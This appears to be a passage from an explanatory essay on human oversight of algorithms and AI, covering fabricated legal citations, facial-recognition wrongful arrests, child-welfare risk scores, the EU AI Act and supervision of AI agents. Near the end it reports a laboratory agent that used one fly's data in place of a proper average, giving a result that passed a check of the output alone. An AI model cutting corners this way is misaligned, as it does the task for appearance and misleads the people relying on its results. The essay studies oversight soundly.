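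A second signature helps only if the person signing checks the work. In *Mata*, the lawyer who signed the brief relied on the one who had written it. In *Al-Haroun*, an English case from 2025, a solicitor filed documents that relied on the client's own legal research. The documents cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The High Court, which considered the case together with *Ayinde*, said that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources. It also said that guidance alone was not enough, and that the profession's leaders had to take practical steps to make sure lawyers comply.

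Other judges have reached similar conclusions about penalties. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reasoning that fines and embarrassment had not deterred others. Some American judges also require lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its output. These requirements add little to lawyers' legal duties under Rule 11, though they may remind lawyers of them.

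Courts have made the same mistake. In October 2025, two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, acknowledged that staff members had used AI to help draft orders containing serious errors. Both said the orders had gone out before the usual review was complete. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors, and the judges withdrew the orders.

In *Mata*, the lawyers' own review failed, but their opponents, who had good reason to look for mistakes, found the fake cases before the judge relied on them. A lawsuit can therefore end in a sound judgment even if one side's filings are unreliable. However, the other side pays for the checking, and an opponent without a lawyer may be unable to do it.

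Software could do the simplest part of the check, confirming that each cited case exists, before anyone files a document. The assistant for default judgments already makes a similar check, confirming that each quotation appears in the case file. Software that only confirms a case exists would not detect whether it supports the argument, so someone would still have to read the decisions.

### What the counts leave out

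Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. By November 2025 it had more than 500 cases, many of them involving people without lawyers. That is enough to show that the problem matters, but not what share of AI-assisted filings contain invented material, because nobody knows how many such filings there are.

The 15 wrongful arrests have the same limitation. If they came from 1,500 arrests that followed a match, 1% of those arrests were wrongful. If they came from 150,000, the rate was 0.01%. At least 196 agencies had access to the Florida database alone in 2022, and the number of searches that led to an arrest is unknown. No one reports the cases in which an officer drops a match after noticing that the man lives 300 miles away.

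The known cases are probably also an undercount. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Lynch over a $50 sale of crack cocaine after a facial recognition search. The software had rated the match as low-confidence, but an analyst sent officers Lynch's photograph and criminal history. Lynch said the match was wrong, but according to the ACLU, he could not get enough information about the search to challenge it. Other defendants may never learn that police used facial recognition.

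Detroit's audit should be more informative than a list of lawsuits because it isn't limited to cases where someone sued, but it won't include the matches that officers investigated and correctly rejected.

### Child-welfare workers who overrode bad scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has better records of how people respond to an AI. Since 2016, workers who answer its child-welfare hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 for each report. A statistical model calculates the score by estimating the risk that authorities will later remove the child from home. The workers decide whether the county should investigate. For the highest scores, the county investigates by default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to override that.

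For a time, a technical fault fed incorrect data into the model, so some of the scores on the workers' screens were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required approval.

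The workers had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history, so they could notice when a score did not fit the other evidence. This seems to explain their overrides better than general distrust of the software, which would have led them to override correct scores as often as wrong ones.

In this study, a score was "wrong" if it differed from the one the model would have given with correct data, but even that intended score could misjudge a child's risk. The result therefore shows that workers partly made up for a technical fault, but not that they made good decisions about children in general.

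Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied four years of decisions in the same county. The gap between Black and white children's investigation rates would have been 20% if the algorithm had decided alone, but the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's weaknesses.

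A smaller gap does not necessarily mean more accurate decisions, and Cheng and colleagues' findings on accuracy were less clear-cut. The 20% figure is a calculation, because the algorithm never decided alone. Still, both studies support the idea that human discretion can limit the harm from a faulty tool.

Dillon's investigator also had independent evidence, including the number-plate search and Dillon's own account, but continued anyway. Access to other evidence is not enough to make the process reliable. The hotline workers may have used their evidence better because their job was to decide whether a report deserved investigation. An investigator who already has a suspect is more likely to look for confirmation.

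### The European Union's oversight rules

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, which include many of those used in policing, hiring, public benefits and border control. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

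Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a match to a face from surveillance footage. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception could therefore remove the second person in situations where a mistake can send someone to jail. Another provision still bars police from basing a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the output of a search of recorded footage.

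These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as facial recognition, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Two people probably would not have prevented Dillon's arrest if both had compared the same blurred picture with the same photograph. The Act's preamble even allows the operator of the system to be one of the two. Because it requires separate evidence, Detroit's settlement offers better protection on this point than Article 14's requirement of separate people.

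### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they have two faults. First, people mostly cannot do what the policies require. They accept bad advice, reject good advice, and often can't tell which is which. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

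Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes a similar complaint about new rules for American government agencies and warns that review can become "procedural theater". Spatola's experiments suggest that people rely on an AI more over time when it simply gives them answers. This reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance. An agency that measured only speed would think the system was successful until it gave wrong guidance.

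The experiments on wrong advice strongly support Green's first criticism, but it is too general. Hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed bad scores, and law students caught most of the default-judgment assistant's mistakes. People seem able to oversee an AI when they have other evidence or can check its answer quickly. A sensible oversight rule would require agencies to show that at least one of these conditions is met.

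The second criticism is harder to test because it depends on what governments would have done without the rule. Perhaps cities would have refused to buy facial recognition if nobody had assured them that matches were only leads. They might also have bought it without any rule, as Detroit apparently did before Williams's arrest.

There is also a good case for having rules that people sometimes break. Osorio can cite his local police department's own policy on matches in his suit, and the officer in Reno had to admit under oath that corroboration was necessary. Without a requirement to check, it would be harder to hold anyone responsible for not checking. Rules can also improve after they fail, as Detroit's did. Green does not propose leaving algorithms unsupervised, so the practical disagreement is mostly about whether an agency should have to prove that its oversight works before it starts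 using an algorithm. It probably should, given how confidently police departments relied on the lead-only rule.

### Overseeing AI agents

With all these tools, a person can look at the output before acting on it. AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions on a computer, may do much of their work before anyone looks at it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, examines what it takes to supervise such agents. Its fieldwork was in a computational biology laboratory, so it offers only indirect evidence about public offices.

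They list four requirements: users need to know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, control what it may do, and be able to step in before a mistake becomes serious. Passi and Singh find that developers tend to provide ways to step in, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, but neglect the first two requirements. Users who can't tell when to press a pause button get little use from it, and they risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent.

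In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those, but it used a single fly for the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the result fell within the accepted range, and a reviewer who looked only at the result would have passed it. The same shortcut with a less typical fly would have given a wrong answer.

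The laboratory also had a quick way to catch some errors. In a task about how flies walk, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines on the plot did not alternate, something had gone wrong. This took far less effort than reading a record of everything the agent had done, but it could miss subtler mistakes, such as the agent shifting every label by one video frame.

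Passi and Singh recommend that organisations that use agents give supervisors enough time, training and authority to intervene, and secure access to the records an investigation would need. They also recommend restricting in advance what an agent can do, much as Utah limited its prescribing AI to a short list of drugs.

Reading the full record of AI agents' work afterwards may take longer than doing the task by hand. In one study, researchers asked a team of five agents which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words. Checking their work would take about half an hour at an ordinary reading speed.
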